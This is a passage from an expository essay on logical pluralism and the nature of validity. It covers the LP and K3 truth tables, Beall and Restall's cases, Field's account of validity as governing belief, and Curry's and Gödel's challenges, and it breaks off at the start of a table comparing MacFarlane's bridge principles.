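# Logical pluralism and the view that disputes about logic are disputes about what logical consequence implies for reasoning and possibility

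## What rival logics disagree about

A conclusion is a logical consequence of an argument's premises when it follows logically from them, and an argument is valid when its conclusion is a logical consequence of its premises. A logic is a theory of which argument forms are valid. Logicians have devised many conflicting logics, and logical pluralism is the view that more than one of them is correct.

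The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example of a valid argument: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it charges high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The conclusion may be false if a premise is false, but it cannot be untrue if the premises are all true. An argument from experience can have true premises and an untrue conclusion. For example, every swan seen so far was white, so Smoothy, who is a swan, is white too. The premises are good evidence, but Smoothy may be a black swan.

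Logical consequence requires more than the impossibility of true premises and an untrue conclusion. Many philosophers hold that water could not have failed to be H2O. If they are right, "this is water" cannot be true while "this is H2O" is untrue. Yet chemists had to discover that, and no logic contains it. The step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin" requires only an understanding of the words, but it still depends on what "cousin" means. Most logicians therefore also require the guarantee to come from the argument's form, which is the pattern that remains when everything except words such as "and", "or", "not" and "all" is replaced with letters. An argument is logically valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion untrue.

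### Five logics

In classical logic, the logic of introductory textbooks, every sentence is either true or false, none is both, and "not-A" is true exactly when A is not. Most of the disputes have been over three principles that hold in classical logic. Excluded middle is the principle that "A or not-A" is a logical truth. Disjunctive syllogism is the rule that B follows from "A or B" and not-A. Explosion is the rule that anything follows from A and not-A. *Logical Pluralism, Indeterminacy and the Normativity of Logic* (Ferrari and Moruzzi, 2020) gives the example of inferring that the moon is made of cheese from the premises that 2 is even and that 2 is not even. The classical defence of explosion is that a contradiction is never true, so the rule can never lead from truth to falsehood.

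Explosion is also harder to give up than it looks. Suppose A and not-A. Then "A or B" follows from A, whatever B is, and B follows from "A or B" and not-A by disjunctive syllogism. Anyone who rejects explosion must reject some part of this argument, usually disjunctive syllogism.

Intuitionistic logic lacks excluded middle and keeps explosion. It is used mainly in constructive mathematics, where proving that something exists requires constructing it. In *Logical pluralism*, the article that started much of the present debate, Beall and Restall (2000) explain the lack of excluded middle with strings of digits in the decimal expansion of π. One can check whether any given string of ten digits consists of zeros, but this does not provide a construction of the claim "either some string of ten is all zeros or none is". For that, a mathematician must find such a string or prove that there is none,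 and checking strings one at a time is not a general method for doing either. Likewise, proving "A or not-A" constructively requires proving A or refuting A, and for many sentences nobody can do either.

Relevant logicians reject explosion because they think premises should have something to do with the conclusion. Beall and Restall model relevant logic with situations, which are parts of the world. In the situation of Restall's household as he writes, it is true that the stereo is playing and false that the television is on, but neither true nor false that Beall, who is elsewhere, is reading. Relevant logicians also admit inconsistent situations, which are ways things could not be, where some sentence and its negation both hold. Explosion fails because everything else need not be true in such a situation.

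Two further logics, K3 and LP, start from the ordinary notions of truth and falsity. Beall (2004) asks whether any sentence is both true and false, and whether every sentence is at least one of the two. K3, or strong Kleene logic, allows gaps, which are sentences that are neither true nor false. A common candidate is a sentence with a name that names nothing. LP, which Priest (1979) proposed in *The logic of paradox*, allows gluts, which are sentences that are both. The standard candidate is the liar, "this sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true.

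LP has three values: true, false and both. An argument is valid in LP if no assignment of values gives every premise the value true or both and the conclusion the value false. The table covers the sentences that occur in explosion and disjunctive syllogism. It gives B only the classical values, true and false, which are enough to find a counterexample.

| A | B | not-A | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
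| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| both | true | both | true |
| **both** | **false** | **both** | **both** |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | false |

In the fourth row, A is both true and false, so not-A is both as well, while B is only false. "A or B" is true because A is true, and also false because A and B are each false. Explosion, which allows inferring B from A and not-A, fails in this row because both premises are true (as well as false) and B is only false. Disjunctive syllogism, which allows inferring B from "A or B" and not-A, fails for the same reason. Removing the two rows in which A is both leaves the classical table, where neither rule has a counterexample. If "if A then B" means no more than "not-A or B", then it is also both true and false in the fourth row, so modus ponens, which allows inferring B from A and "if A then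 B", fails in LP too.

Excluded middle is valid in LP because when A is both true and false, so is "A or not-A", which still counts as true. K3 replaces "both" with "neither" throughout the table and counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is simply true whenever its premises are. The premises in the fourth row are now untrue, so the row is no longer a counterexample to explosion or disjunctive syllogism, and both are valid again. But excluded middle fails, because when A is neither true nor false, so is "A or not-A".

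### One correct logic, several or none

Logical monism is the view that exactly one logic is correct. *Pluralistic perspectives on logic* (Caret and Kouri Kissel 2020) describes it as the traditional assumption from Aristotle to Frege. Some monists hold that the correct logic is LP or intuitionistic logic rather than classical logic. Pluralists hold that more than one logic is correct, and logical nihilists hold that none is.

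Logical nihilists can accept the inference from "snow is white" and "if snow is white, grass is green" to "grass is green". But they deny, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* explains, that every argument of that form leads from true premises to a true conclusion. They look for odd expressions that break even the simplest rules. For example, if A is a sentence that is true whenever it occurs as a premise and false whenever it occurs as a conclusion, then the inference from A to A leads from truth to falsehood. Critics reply that such a sentence involves a kind of equivocation, so the inference is not a real instance of the rule.

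Pluralism also takes many forms. Rudolf Carnap held in the 1930s that everyone is free to build a language with whatever rules of inference suit the purpose, and that the question of which rules are right does not arise outside a chosen language. Most of the current debate starts instead from Beall and Restall, who defend pluralism within a single language. They begin with a definition that nearly all logicians accept in some form: an argument is valid if there is no case in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is not. Which arguments are valid then depends on what counts as a case. Beall and Restall argue that the ordinary notion of consequence does not settle this, and that "case" has several equally good precise readings.

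If cases are complete and consistent possible worlds, or textbook set-theoretic models, the result is classical logic. If cases are situations, some of them incomplete or inconsistent, the result is relevant logic. If they are constructions, meaning stages in building mathematical proofs, the result is intuitionistic logic. Excluded middle is valid over worlds but not over constructions, and on this view there is no further question of whether it is "really" valid. Restall has compared that question to asking whether a function is really smooth without saying whether "smooth" means continuous or differentiable.

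In *Logical Pluralism* (2006), Beall and Restall accept a reading of "case" only if it meets three conditions, which Ferrari and Moruzzi set out as follows. The premises of a valid argument must necessitate its conclusion (necessity), the argument must be valid purely in virtue of its form (formality), and it must be wrong to accept the premises while rejecting the conclusion (normativity). The basic definition already excludes some systems. Whatever a case is, A is true in every case in which A is true, so a system in which A does not follow from A does not count as a logic under this definition, and neither does one in which valid steps do not chain together.

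A monist can accept the definition but reject pluralism by taking "every case" to mean every case of every kind. Only the arguments valid in all of Beall and Restall's logics would then be really valid, and there would be one true logic. Beall and Restall reply that there is no principled place to stop adding kinds of case. If all of them count, perhaps the only valid inference left is from A to A, which they think would be a bizarre result. A nihilist would say that even that inference is invalid. The reply has force only for someone who already finds so weak a logic unacceptable.

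### What is left to dispute

According to Beall and Restall's pluralism, rival logicians can both be right because they are talking about different things. A classical logician who calls disjunctive syllogism valid is talking about worlds, while a relevant logician who calls it invalid is talking about situations. But many people in these debates think the other side is wrong, and it is surprisingly hard to say what they disagree about.

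Hartry Field raises the difficulty in *What is Logical Validity?*. An argument is classically valid if it preserves truth on every classical assignment of truth and falsity. This definition is mathematical, so whether an argument satisfies it is a mathematical question. Someone who rejects disjunctive syllogism but accepts a bare minimum of mathematics will agree that it is classically valid, and will conclude that some classically valid arguments are not valid. Likewise, a classical logician can read the table above and agree that explosion is invalid in LP, but still accept explosion. Proofs do not resolve the disagreement either, because two people can agree about what can be derived in a system of rules and still disagree about whether the derivations are valid. Field concludes that being valid in a particular logic, even the logic one favours, is different from being valid. Rival logicians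 agree about which arguments are valid in each logic, so the mathematics does not settle their dispute.

The dispute may be only about words. W. V. O. Quine thought that someone who seriously questions the basic laws of negation has stopped talking about negation. Ole Hjortland, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, distinguishes two ways a dispute about logic could be verbal. The parties might mean different things by "valid", or by "not" and "or". Either way, they would not be in conflict. Field answers the suggestion about "not" and "or" by pointing out that J. J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford had rival theories of the electron even though, on some ways of counting meanings, they meant different things by the word. A difference in meaning of that loose sort does not show that a disagreement is merely verbal, and it is doubtful that anyone can offer a stricter sort that would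 settle the matter.

Beall and Restall allow for some real disagreements. They reject the view of some intuitionists that an argument from a true premise to "B or not-B" can have an untrue conclusion. Beall also thinks that some contradictions are actually true, so that disjunctive syllogism sometimes leads from true premises to an untrue conclusion. Restall disagrees, though both accept that the rule is relevantly invalid. In each example, the parties differ over what is true or could be true, and their disagreement can be stated without the word "valid".

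One can generalize that observation into an answer to the puzzle. The answer consists of three separate claims that people often conflate.

Logicians can treat the relation "follows logically from" as primitive, meaning that they do not define it in terms of other notions, and Field argues that they should. This prevents anyone from settling a dispute by writing down a definition of "valid" that one side already satisfies.

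On this view, logicians should argue over what consequence implies. Suppose a detective fully believes that the butler or the gardener did it, and fully believes that the butler did not. If disjunctive syllogism is valid, then on Field's account the detective should not hold those beliefs without also fully believing that the gardener did it. Someone who rejects the rule does not accept that constraint, at least not on grounds of logic. The two sides therefore disagree about what logic requires of the detective's beliefs, not about a word. John MacFarlane named the principles that link validity to such constraints "bridge principles". Steinberger's *Consequence and Normative Guidance* explains that they connect a theory of logic to a theory of reasoning. Other principles connect validity to metaphysical possibility, which concerns how things could have been in the widest sense, not merely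 for all anyone knows. On these principles, if an argument is valid, its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is untrue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, MacFarlane hopes that a better understanding of how consequence constrains reasoning will help settle old disputes about the nature of validity.

The claim about plurality is that different logics may be answers to different questions. Restall's position shows how. He thinks that all possible worlds are consistent, so he holds that disjunctive syllogism could never lead from truth to untruth. He also holds that its conclusion fails in some situations where its premises hold, namely inconsistent situations that are part of no possible world. Classical logic suits the question about possible worlds and relevant logic suits the question about situations, so pluralism seems to follow.

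Pluralism does not follow from the claims that consequence should be left undefined and that its implications are what matters. A monist can accept both and hold that a single logic gets all the implications right. Pluralism does not require leaving consequence undefined either, since Beall and Restall base theirs on a definition. Field defends leaving validity undefined and arguing over its implications for belief, but he urges caution about concluding that several logics are correct. Some logics track more than truth, such as how often a proof uses each premise. If one logician rejects an inference only because of an extra goal that the other does not share, Field thinks their disagreement is probably just verbal. Two logics could both be correct because they are meant for different questions, but then they would not be rivals.

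## Why logical consequence might be left undefined

There are three standard definitions of a valid argument. On the first, the conclusion is true in every model in which the premises are true. On the second, there is a proof of the conclusion from the premises. On the third, the argument's form guarantees that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field rejects all three and explains validity by its role in governing belief. He argues for this account largely from the failures of the three definitions.

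### Truth in all models

A model represents an interpretation of a language mathematically. It consists of a set of objects, called the domain, and an assignment of an object in the domain to each name and a set of those objects to each predicate. If the domain is the whole numbers, "Fido" might name 3 and "barks" might apply to the odd numbers, which makes "Fido barks" true in that model.

Rival logicians agree about which arguments pass a test of this kind, as the dispute over disjunctive syllogism showed. Field compares the point to G. E. Moore's "open question" argument about definitions of "good". A competent speaker can grant that an argument is classically valid and still sensibly ask whether it is valid. Field thinks this counts only against definitions that leave the question open, so each proposed definition needs its own examination.

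Murzi and Carrara (2014), in *More reflections on consequence*, reply that the open question proves little. Following MacFarlane, they say that logical truth and truth in all set-theoretic models are trivially different concepts. The serious proposal is that a logical truth is true on all possible interpretations of the language's non-logical terms, and set-theoretic models only represent these interpretations. This version avoids Field's objection, because rival logicians disagree about which interpretations are possible. Someone who thinks that a sentence can be both true and false will admit interpretations that a classical logician excludes. But the new version uses "true" and "possible" in their ordinary senses, which makes it very close to the definition in terms of truth-preservation, so it faces the same objections.

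Truth in all models also raises a problem for people who have no doubts about classical logic. The domain of a model is a set, and in standard set theory no set contains everything. No model therefore represents the whole of reality, and it is not obvious that a sentence true in every model must be true. Georg Kreisel's "squeezing argument" of 1967 removes this worry for first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not over properties. Take a standard system of proofs for classical first-order logic:

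1. If the system proves a conclusion from some premises, the argument is valid, because each rule of the system is plainly valid.
2. If an argument is valid, no model makes its premises true and its conclusion untrue.
3. If no model does that, the system contains a proof of the conclusion from the premises. This is the completeness theorem, a standard mathematical result.

Provability, validity and truth-preservation in all models therefore apply to the same arguments. Kreisel's argument shows this without defining validity, and it would have no point if "valid" already meant provable or truth-preserving in all models. As Field notes, an intuitionist will not grant that every rule of the classical system is valid, so the argument cannot settle a dispute between logics.

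Testing validity by models gives odd results in second-order logic, which generalizes over properties as well as objects and has no completeness theorem on its standard interpretation. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so it hardly looks like a matter of logic. Yet either a sentence equivalent to the hypothesis or one equivalent to its negation is true in all second-order models, and so counts as a logical truth. Murzi and Carrara suspect that the fault lies in the standard interpretation of second-order logic, not in the definition of validity.

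### Provability

The open question applies to proofs too. Any logic also has many proof systems, and it seems arbitrary to identify validity with provability in one of them. Validity cannot be provability in at least one system, because any sentence is provable from any other in some system. The logician Arthur Prior illustrated this with an invented connective, "tonk". From A, one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", one may infer B, so the two rules together lead from any sentence to any other. Allowing only systems whose rules are valid would exclude tonk, but it would make the definition circular.

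Murzi and Carrara describe a way to exclude tonk without mentioning validity. Many logicians require the rules for a logical word to be in harmony, meaning that what one may infer from a sentence containing the word matches what one needs to establish it. The rules for "and" are in harmony because A and B together establish "A and B", from which one can infer A and B but nothing more. The rules for tonk are not, because A alone establishes "A tonk B", from which one can infer B. One could define validity as provability by harmonious rules, perhaps with some further conditions.

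Harmony does not settle the dispute between classical and intuitionistic logic, however. The usual rules for classical negation are not in harmony, because they allow inferring A from not-not-A. Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz took this to favour intuitionistic logic. But other logicians have formulated classical logic with harmonious rules for both asserting and denying sentences. A classical logician and an intuitionist can agree about all this and still disagree about excluded middle, so Field's question of whether a harmonious rule is valid remains open.

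### Truth-preservation and Curry's paradox

Defining validity as necessary truth-preservation in virtue of form does not make disputes about logic verbal, since rival logicians disagree about which arguments preserve truth. Field has two objections to the definition.

The milder one concerns the word "necessary". If someone thinks that "A or not-A" is not valid for some sentence A, then by the definition they must think it is not necessary. Normally, what is not necessary could fail to hold, which suggests a possible situation in which it is not the case that A or not-A. A cannot hold in that situation, because "A or not-A" would then hold too. But if A does not hold, not-A does, and so does "A or not-A", which is a contradiction. To avoid it, an opponent of excluded middle has to deny that whatever is not necessary could fail to hold. Field thinks this is the right move, but that it leaves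 a notion of necessity which nobody understands independently of logical truth. If so, necessity cannot explain what validity is.

Field's main objection to defining validity as necessary truth-preservation is that the definition gives the wrong results. This is surprising, because there is a natural argument that the two must coincide, which he sets out in his half of *The Normative Role of Logic* (Field and Milne, 2009). Suppose the argument from A to B is valid. A sentence and the statement that it is true seem interchangeable, so the argument from "A is true" to "B is true" should also be valid. When a conclusion follows from an assumption, conditional proof usually lets one assert a conditional that no longer depends on the assumption, so "If A is true, then B is true" is a valid sentence. A valid sentence is necessarily true because of its form, so the argument from A to B necessarily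 preserves truth. The same steps in reverse, with modus ponens in place of conditional proof, lead from truth-preservation back to validity.

Each rule in this argument looks harmless. But the logician Haskell Curry found that the rules together prove anything at all. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then 0 = 1". Sentences can refer to themselves in this way, and arithmetic provides a rigorous method for constructing them. Now reason as follows:

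1. Assume that K is true.
2. Then K holds, which is to say that if K is true, then 0 = 1.
3. By modus ponens from lines 1 and 2, 0 = 1.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derive 0 = 1 from the assumption that K is true. By conditional proof, if K is true, then 0 = 1.
5. Line 4 is K itself, and it no longer depends on the assumption. So K holds, and K is true.
6. By modus ponens from lines 4 and 5, 0 = 1.

The same steps prove any other sentence put in place of "0 = 1". They do not use negation, so rejecting explosion or excluded middle does not block the proof. Blocking it requires rejecting conditional proof, modus ponens or the free exchange of A with "A is true". Rejecting any of these also removes a step from the natural argument that validity coincides with truth-preservation.

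Field gives up conditional proof, as many others do, and accepts lines 1 to 3. He rejects K because it leads to 0 = 1. Suppose he called the argument from "K is true" to "0 = 1" valid, and "valid" meant "truth-preserving". He would then be saying that if K is true, 0 = 1. That claim is K itself, so 0 = 1 would follow. On this definition, he cannot call the argument valid even though he relies on it.

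Other philosophers keep conditional proof and restrict the exchange of A with "A is true". Many of them think that the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is neither true nor false, and so conclude that it is not true. But that is what the liar sentence states, so they have to add that their own conclusion is not true either. Field finds this odd in any case, and the definition of validity makes it odder, because reasoning they accept does not count as valid when its conclusion is not true.

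If validity is defined as truth preservation, it also includes an inference that some philosophers reject, from "the liar is not true" to "it is true that the liar is not true". They accept the premise and deny the conclusion. But many of them also accept every sentence of the form "if it is true that A, then it is true that it is true that A". Given those sentences, the inference preserves truth, so it is valid under this definition.

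The trouble in all these examples comes from sentences that refer to their own truth. Leaving vagueness aside, Field agrees that validity and necessary truth-preservation coincide for ordinary sentences. He also thinks that all valid sentences are true, and that no valid argument is a clear case of failing to preserve truth. He rejects the claim that the argument from "K is true" to "0 = 1" preserves truth, but he does not accept that it has a true premise and an untrue conclusion, much as he rejects some instances of excluded middle without accepting their negations. In Field and Milne, he describes the rules he uses as preserving truth "when it matters", because nobody could establish K or reasonably believe it. He does not offer this as a definition of validity because he finds the phrase too vague.

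### Gödel's theorem

A further argument uses Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem concerns theories made up of axioms and rules of inference, in which a computer could check whether a supposed proof is correct. Mathematicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so a theory that contains enough arithmetic can express the statement that it is consistent. By the theorem, if the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that statement.

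This is puzzling, because there seems to be an easy proof of consistency:

1. All the axioms are true.
2. All the rules of inference preserve truth.
3. Every proof starts from axioms and proceeds by the rules, so everything that the theory proves is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so the theory does not prove it.
5. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including "0 = 1". So the theory is consistent.

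If a theory could prove that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, it could also prove that all its theorems are true, and therefore that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency.

Ordinary mathematics avoids the puzzle because it cannot state the argument. Alfred Tarski showed that no theory in classical logic can contain a general notion of truth that obeys the expected laws, so mathematicians use truth in a model instead. Some theories do contain a general notion of truth, because they weaken either the logic or the laws of truth. According to Field and Milne, every interesting theory of this sort becomes inconsistent if one adds either that all its axioms are true or that all its rules preserve truth. Theories that treat the liar as neither true nor false imply that some of their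 own axioms are untrue. In most of the others, the inconsistency comes from adding that a particular rule preserves truth, usually modus ponens or a rule for truth.

A theory's rules may preserve truth even if the theory cannot prove that they do. Similarly, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Leaving validity undefined does not remove the limit on proving that rules preserve truth. Field thinks that all valid sentences are true, but admits that nobody can prove this of the sentences their own logic counts as valid, even with free use of that logic.

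Gödel's theorem is a greater threat to someone who wants to assert that valid arguments preserve truth. As Schechter explains in *Epistemic Characterizations of Validity and Level-Bridging Principles*, it seems that someone who accepts a theory's axioms as true and its rules as valid should be able to add both claims to the theory without contradiction. If valid rules preserve truth, this person should be able to add that principle too. But the enlarged theory could then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. A natural diagnosis is that the principle is the source of the inconsistency.

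### Ways to keep truth-preservation

Not everyone accepts that diagnosis. Lines 1 to 3 of Curry's argument use the assumption that K is true twice, once to obtain K and again as a premise of modus ponens, but line 4 treats the assumption as used only once. This step relies on contraction, the principle that whatever follows from two uses of a premise follows from one. In *Validity and Truth-Preservation* (2015), Murzi and Shapiro argue that the standard objections to truth-preservation, including those from Curry and Gödel, break down if one restricts contraction and takes care over how several premises combine.

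Another response is to replace the single notion of truth with a hierarchy of notions, each applying only to sentences at lower levels. Murzi and Carrara point out that one can then say that valid arguments preserve truth, although no single statement of the principle covers every level.

Murzi and Carrara offer a reason to give up contraction, basic as it may seem, that does not depend on wanting to define validity. Let V be the sentence "The argument from V to '0 = 1' is valid". Suppose V. Then the argument from V to "0 = 1" is valid, and V is its premise, so 0 = 1. We have now derived 0 = 1 from V, so the argument is valid. That is what V states, so V holds, and therefore 0 = 1. The derivation does not use conditional proof, so Field's answer to Curry does not help. It uses only contraction and two rules about validity. The first is that if B is derivable from A, the argument from A to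 B is valid. The second allows inferring B from A and the claim that the argument from A to B is valid.

Murzi and Carrara conclude that validity is as paradoxical as truth. They accept that the paradox does not affect purely logical validity, which is provably consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. The derivation depends on arithmetic and on the rules for "valid", neither of which is part of logic in the narrow sense. But they argue that a wider notion of validity, which also covers steps that depend on the meaning of words such as "cousin", is the one that matters in everyday reasoning.

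In *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, Field (2017) describes giving up contraction as a radical solution. According to *Naïve validity*, a later reply, his objection is that no coherent notion of validity obeys both rules. The reply proposes one that does, "grounded validity". In the resulting logic, A does not always follow from A, and Beall and Restall would not count such a system as a logic.

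The objection to defining validity as truth-preservation therefore applies only to those who want to keep contraction and apply a single notion of truth to every sentence. One can save the definition by giving up either of these, but there are strong reasons to keep both. Murzi and Shapiro grant that even if all valid arguments preserve truth, explaining what the notion of validity does will require normative considerations about belief, like Field's.

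### What "undefined" means

Field thinks an undefined notion need not be mysterious. Logicians explain "not" and "and" by showing how to reason with them, without defining them in simpler terms. Field explains "valid" the same way, through what he calls its conceptual role. To regard an argument as valid is, in large part, to accept a constraint, like the one on the detective's beliefs, against fully believing the premises without fully believing the conclusion. A more general version limits how far one's credence in the conclusion may fall below one's credences in the premises.

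This explains what is wrong with Achilles in a Lewis Carroll story, at least as Field uses him. Achilles holds that every instance of modus ponens is valid and fully accepts the premises of one instance, but knowingly refuses to accept its conclusion, so he is not clear about what validity is.

Field compares validity with chance. If an atom has a 2 per cent chance of decaying in the next minute, this is a fact about the atom, not about what anyone ought to believe. But someone who knows the chance, has no other relevant information, and is 90 per cent confident that the atom will decay has not understood what a chance is. It also seems unlikely that anyone will find a way to define chance in other terms. Defining it as frequency does not work, although a claim about chance that departs drastically from stable frequencies is plainly wrong. Field thinks that truth-preservation is related to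 validity in much the same way. It is wrong to call an argument valid if it definitely fails to preserve truth, but this does not make truth-preservation a definition of validity.

He also denies that "this argument is valid" means "one ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion". He argues briefly that such a definition would "sully the purity of logic" with normative terms whose exact content is unclear. But a role described in this much detail may still effectively be a definition.

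Models and proofs still matter on this view because they help people who accept different logics understand one another. If a logician tells an opponent that the valid arguments are those that preserve truth, the opponent learns almost nothing about the logician's own logic, because the two disagree about which arguments preserve truth. A description of the models or rules is much more informative, because models and proofs are mathematical objects, and many non-classical logicians accept classical reasoning about such objects. For instance, someone who doubts excluded middle only for sentences containing "true" has no reason to doubt it when studying proofs, and so will draw the same conclusions from the description as a classical logician would.

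### Definitions in terms of knowledge or belief

If validity is so closely tied to belief, one might define it by that tie, for example by calling an argument valid if its conclusion is knowable whenever its premises are. Other proposals replace knowledge with conclusive evidence or rational commitment. Schechter thinks the best reason for such a definition is that it would explain why validity matters. If validity were only a property of models or formal proofs, it would be a mystery why it should affect what people ought to believe.

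But definitions of this kind count too many arguments as valid. Consider the sentence "there is an even number of stars, but nobody can know that there is". Anyone who knew this would know that there is an even number of stars, and would also know that nobody can know that. Since whatever is known is true, this is a contradiction, so the sentence is unknowable. The condition "if it is knowable, so is 0 = 1" therefore holds trivially, and the argument from the sentence to "0 = 1" is valid by the definition, even though the sentence could easily be true. With a few familiar rules, including conditional proof, it also follows that "if there is an even number of stars, it is knowable that there is" is valid, as is every other sentence of the same form.

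A definition in terms of rational commitment does not face quite the same problem, because people can be committed to falsehoods. But plausibly, anyone committed to a claim is also committed to the claim that they are committed to it. The definition would then count the argument from "it is raining" to "I am committed to the claim that it is raining" as valid. A definition in terms of credence would count an argument as valid if no ideally rational person could have less credence in its conclusion than in its premise. Given plausible principles about rational credence in claims about rational credence, this definition makes "if A, then the rational credence in A is not low" a valid sentence. That cannot be right, because A can be true when the evidence for it is scarce or misleading.

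One can avoid these results by rejecting one of the principles used to derive them, or by changing the definition. Schechter suggests defining validity in terms of credence in the conclusion given the premises, or in terms of what it is rational to accept under a supposition. Both definitions seem to escape the problem, since someone who supposes that the number of stars is even and that nobody can know this does not have to accept that 0 = 1. They may still be circular, if explaining the conditional attitudes requires the notion of validity. Field also finds it plausible that one could recover a logic from constraints on conditional credences, although he does not treat these constraints as a definition.

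Schechter's objection applies only to definitions and other claims that some condition on knowledge or belief is both necessary and sufficient for validity. It does not affect one-way principles, which go from the validity of an argument to what a reasoner should believe. One can accept such principles and leave validity undefined.

### A dilemma for any definition

Otávio Bueno argues in *Logical Uncertainty* (2022), without relying on any paradox, that no analysis of logical consequence can succeed. He takes an analysis to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a notion without presupposing that notion. If an analysis draws no sharp line between logical words, such as "and" and "all", and non-logical words, such as "water" and "cousin", it cannot separate logical consequence from mathematical, metaphysical or physical consequence. If it does draw one, Bueno thinks that the line ultimately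 depends on the notion of logical consequence, so the analysis is circular. He concludes that the notion is too basic to analyse.

The charge of circularity is open to question, because some accounts of the line between logical and non-logical notions do not mention consequence. On the best-known one, which Murzi and Carrara report, a notion is logical if it is unaffected by any rearrangement of the objects in the domain. "All" passes this test, since swapping Ann and Bob does not change whether all the objects have been counted. "Is a president" fails, because the swap may put a non-president in a president's place. Etchemendy objects that an account of this kind would be correct only by luck. If the universe happened to be finite, a claim about how many objects there are could be true on every reinterpretation of the non-logical words, and so would count as a logical truth. Murzi and Carrara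 reply that one can also require an argument to preserve truth necessarily. A claim that there are fewer than a certain number of objects would then not count as a logical truth, since there could have been more.

Following a suggestion of Tarski's, Field says that we may not need a general notion of logical validity, only validity relative to a choice of logical words. An argument can be valid because of "and", "or" and "not", or because of those words together with "all" and "some". On this approach, the question of whether an argument is logically valid is incomplete until the words are specified. Bueno could answer that his argument is about the general notion, and that giving it up is not a way of analysing it. But the same reply would count against Field, who relies on logical form when he first states his constraint on belief.

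## From consequence to norms for belief and reasoning

Anyone who explains consequence by its role in governing belief has to describe that role. This is easy to overlook because rules of logic resemble instructions. Understood as a claim about consequence, modus ponens is the claim that B follows from A and "if A then B", and this would hold even if nobody ever thought about those premises or that conclusion. The claim does not mention belief or include any advice, although it can sound like advice to infer B on coming to believe the premises.

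Frege wrote that the laws of logic "prescribe universally the way in which one ought to think". But Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, also quotes Frege's view that any law about how things are, including the laws of geometry and physics, prescribes thinking in agreement with it. If logic governed belief only in this sense, a dispute about validity would be about belief only in the way that a dispute about the age of the Earth is.

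### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman argued that logic has no closer connection to belief than other sciences do. As Field (2009) summarizes the position in *What Is the Normative Role of Logic*, logic is the science of which forms of argument must preserve truth, and rational people try to have correct views about this, just as they do about physics and sociology.

According to Harman, philosophers expect more of logic because they confuse it with a theory of reasoning. Logic studies fixed relations between propositions, while a theory of reasoning is about how people should form, revise and give up beliefs, and these are psychological events that take time. Steinberger calls the task of finding an informative general principle that connects the two "Harman's skeptical challenge".

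The obvious candidate for a norm linking consequence to belief is that people ought to believe whatever follows logically from what they believe. Harman and others have raised several kinds of objection to it.

The detective believes that the butler or the gardener did it and that the butler did not. She now learns that the gardener was abroad that night. If people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, she ought to believe that the gardener did it anyway. But the sensible response is to give up one of her earlier beliefs, and the validity of disjunctive syllogism does not settle which one. John Broome adds that every claim follows from itself, so the principle also implies that people ought to believe everything they already believe, however they came to believe it.

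Another problem is clutter. "Vienna is the capital of Austria" entails that either Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard, along with infinitely many other claims of this kind. Spending time and memory on them would be irrational. Other consequences are impossible to derive in practice. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, including those whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

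The hardest case is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. An author has written a long, carefully researched book and has good grounds for each claim in it. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she disbelieves an obvious consequence of what she believes, namely that everything in the book is true. Unlike someone who misses a remote theorem for lack of time or memory, she needs no excuse, because she seems to believe exactly what her evidence supports. Field gives a similar example from physics. Classical electrodynamics leads to absurdities when combined with accepted background assumptions, yet a physicist who does not know how best to repair the theory can reasonably think that each part of it is probably right.

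### MacFarlane's family of principles

These cases count against one simple principle, but there are many others. MacFarlane set them out in an unpublished 2004 paper on which most later discussion builds. Each has the form "if C is a logical consequence of certain premises, then one ought to, may, or has reason to treat the premises and C in a certain way".

One choice is how strong to make this claim, which can be stated with "ought", "has a reason to" or "may". Someone who does not do what they ought to do has gone wrong, whereas a reason can be outweighed by better reasons, and "may" expresses only permission.

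The next choice is which part of the conditional "if one believes the premises, one believes the conclusion" the "ought" governs. If it governs only the second half, then if the detective believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion. If it governs the whole conditional, she ought to make it the case that, if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion, and she can comply by ceasing to believe a premise. If it appears in both halves, then if she ought to believe the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion.

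Finally, the principle can require believing C or merely not disbelieving it. Classical logicians usually equate disbelieving C with believing not-C. Defenders of gluts cannot, since they may believe both the liar sentence and its negation without disbelieving either.

Combining three strengths, three scopes and two attitudes gives eighteen principles. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, counts seventy-two, because a principle can also concern credence instead of full belief, and can start from what the reasoner thinks follows instead of what does follow. Four of the eighteen are enough to show how the choices matter. In each, C is a logical consequence of the premises.

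- **Narrow ought:** if one believes the premises, one ought to believe C.
- **Wide ought:** one ought to (believe C if one believes the premises).
- **No disbelief:** one ought to (not disbelieve C if one believes the premises).
- **Wide reason:** one has reason to (believe C if one believes the premises).

Harman's cases suggest that a principle can be too strong, and MacFarlane added tests for whether one is too weak. Someone who firmly believes the premises of a simple argument and disbelieves its conclusion has gone wrong, whatever their other reasons, and MacFarlane called the test based on this strictness. Someone who believes A and believes B but refuses to take any view on "A and B" also seems open to criticism, for a fault called logical obtuseness.

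| Principle | Dropping a premise | Clutter | Remote theorems | Preface | Strictness | Obtuseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
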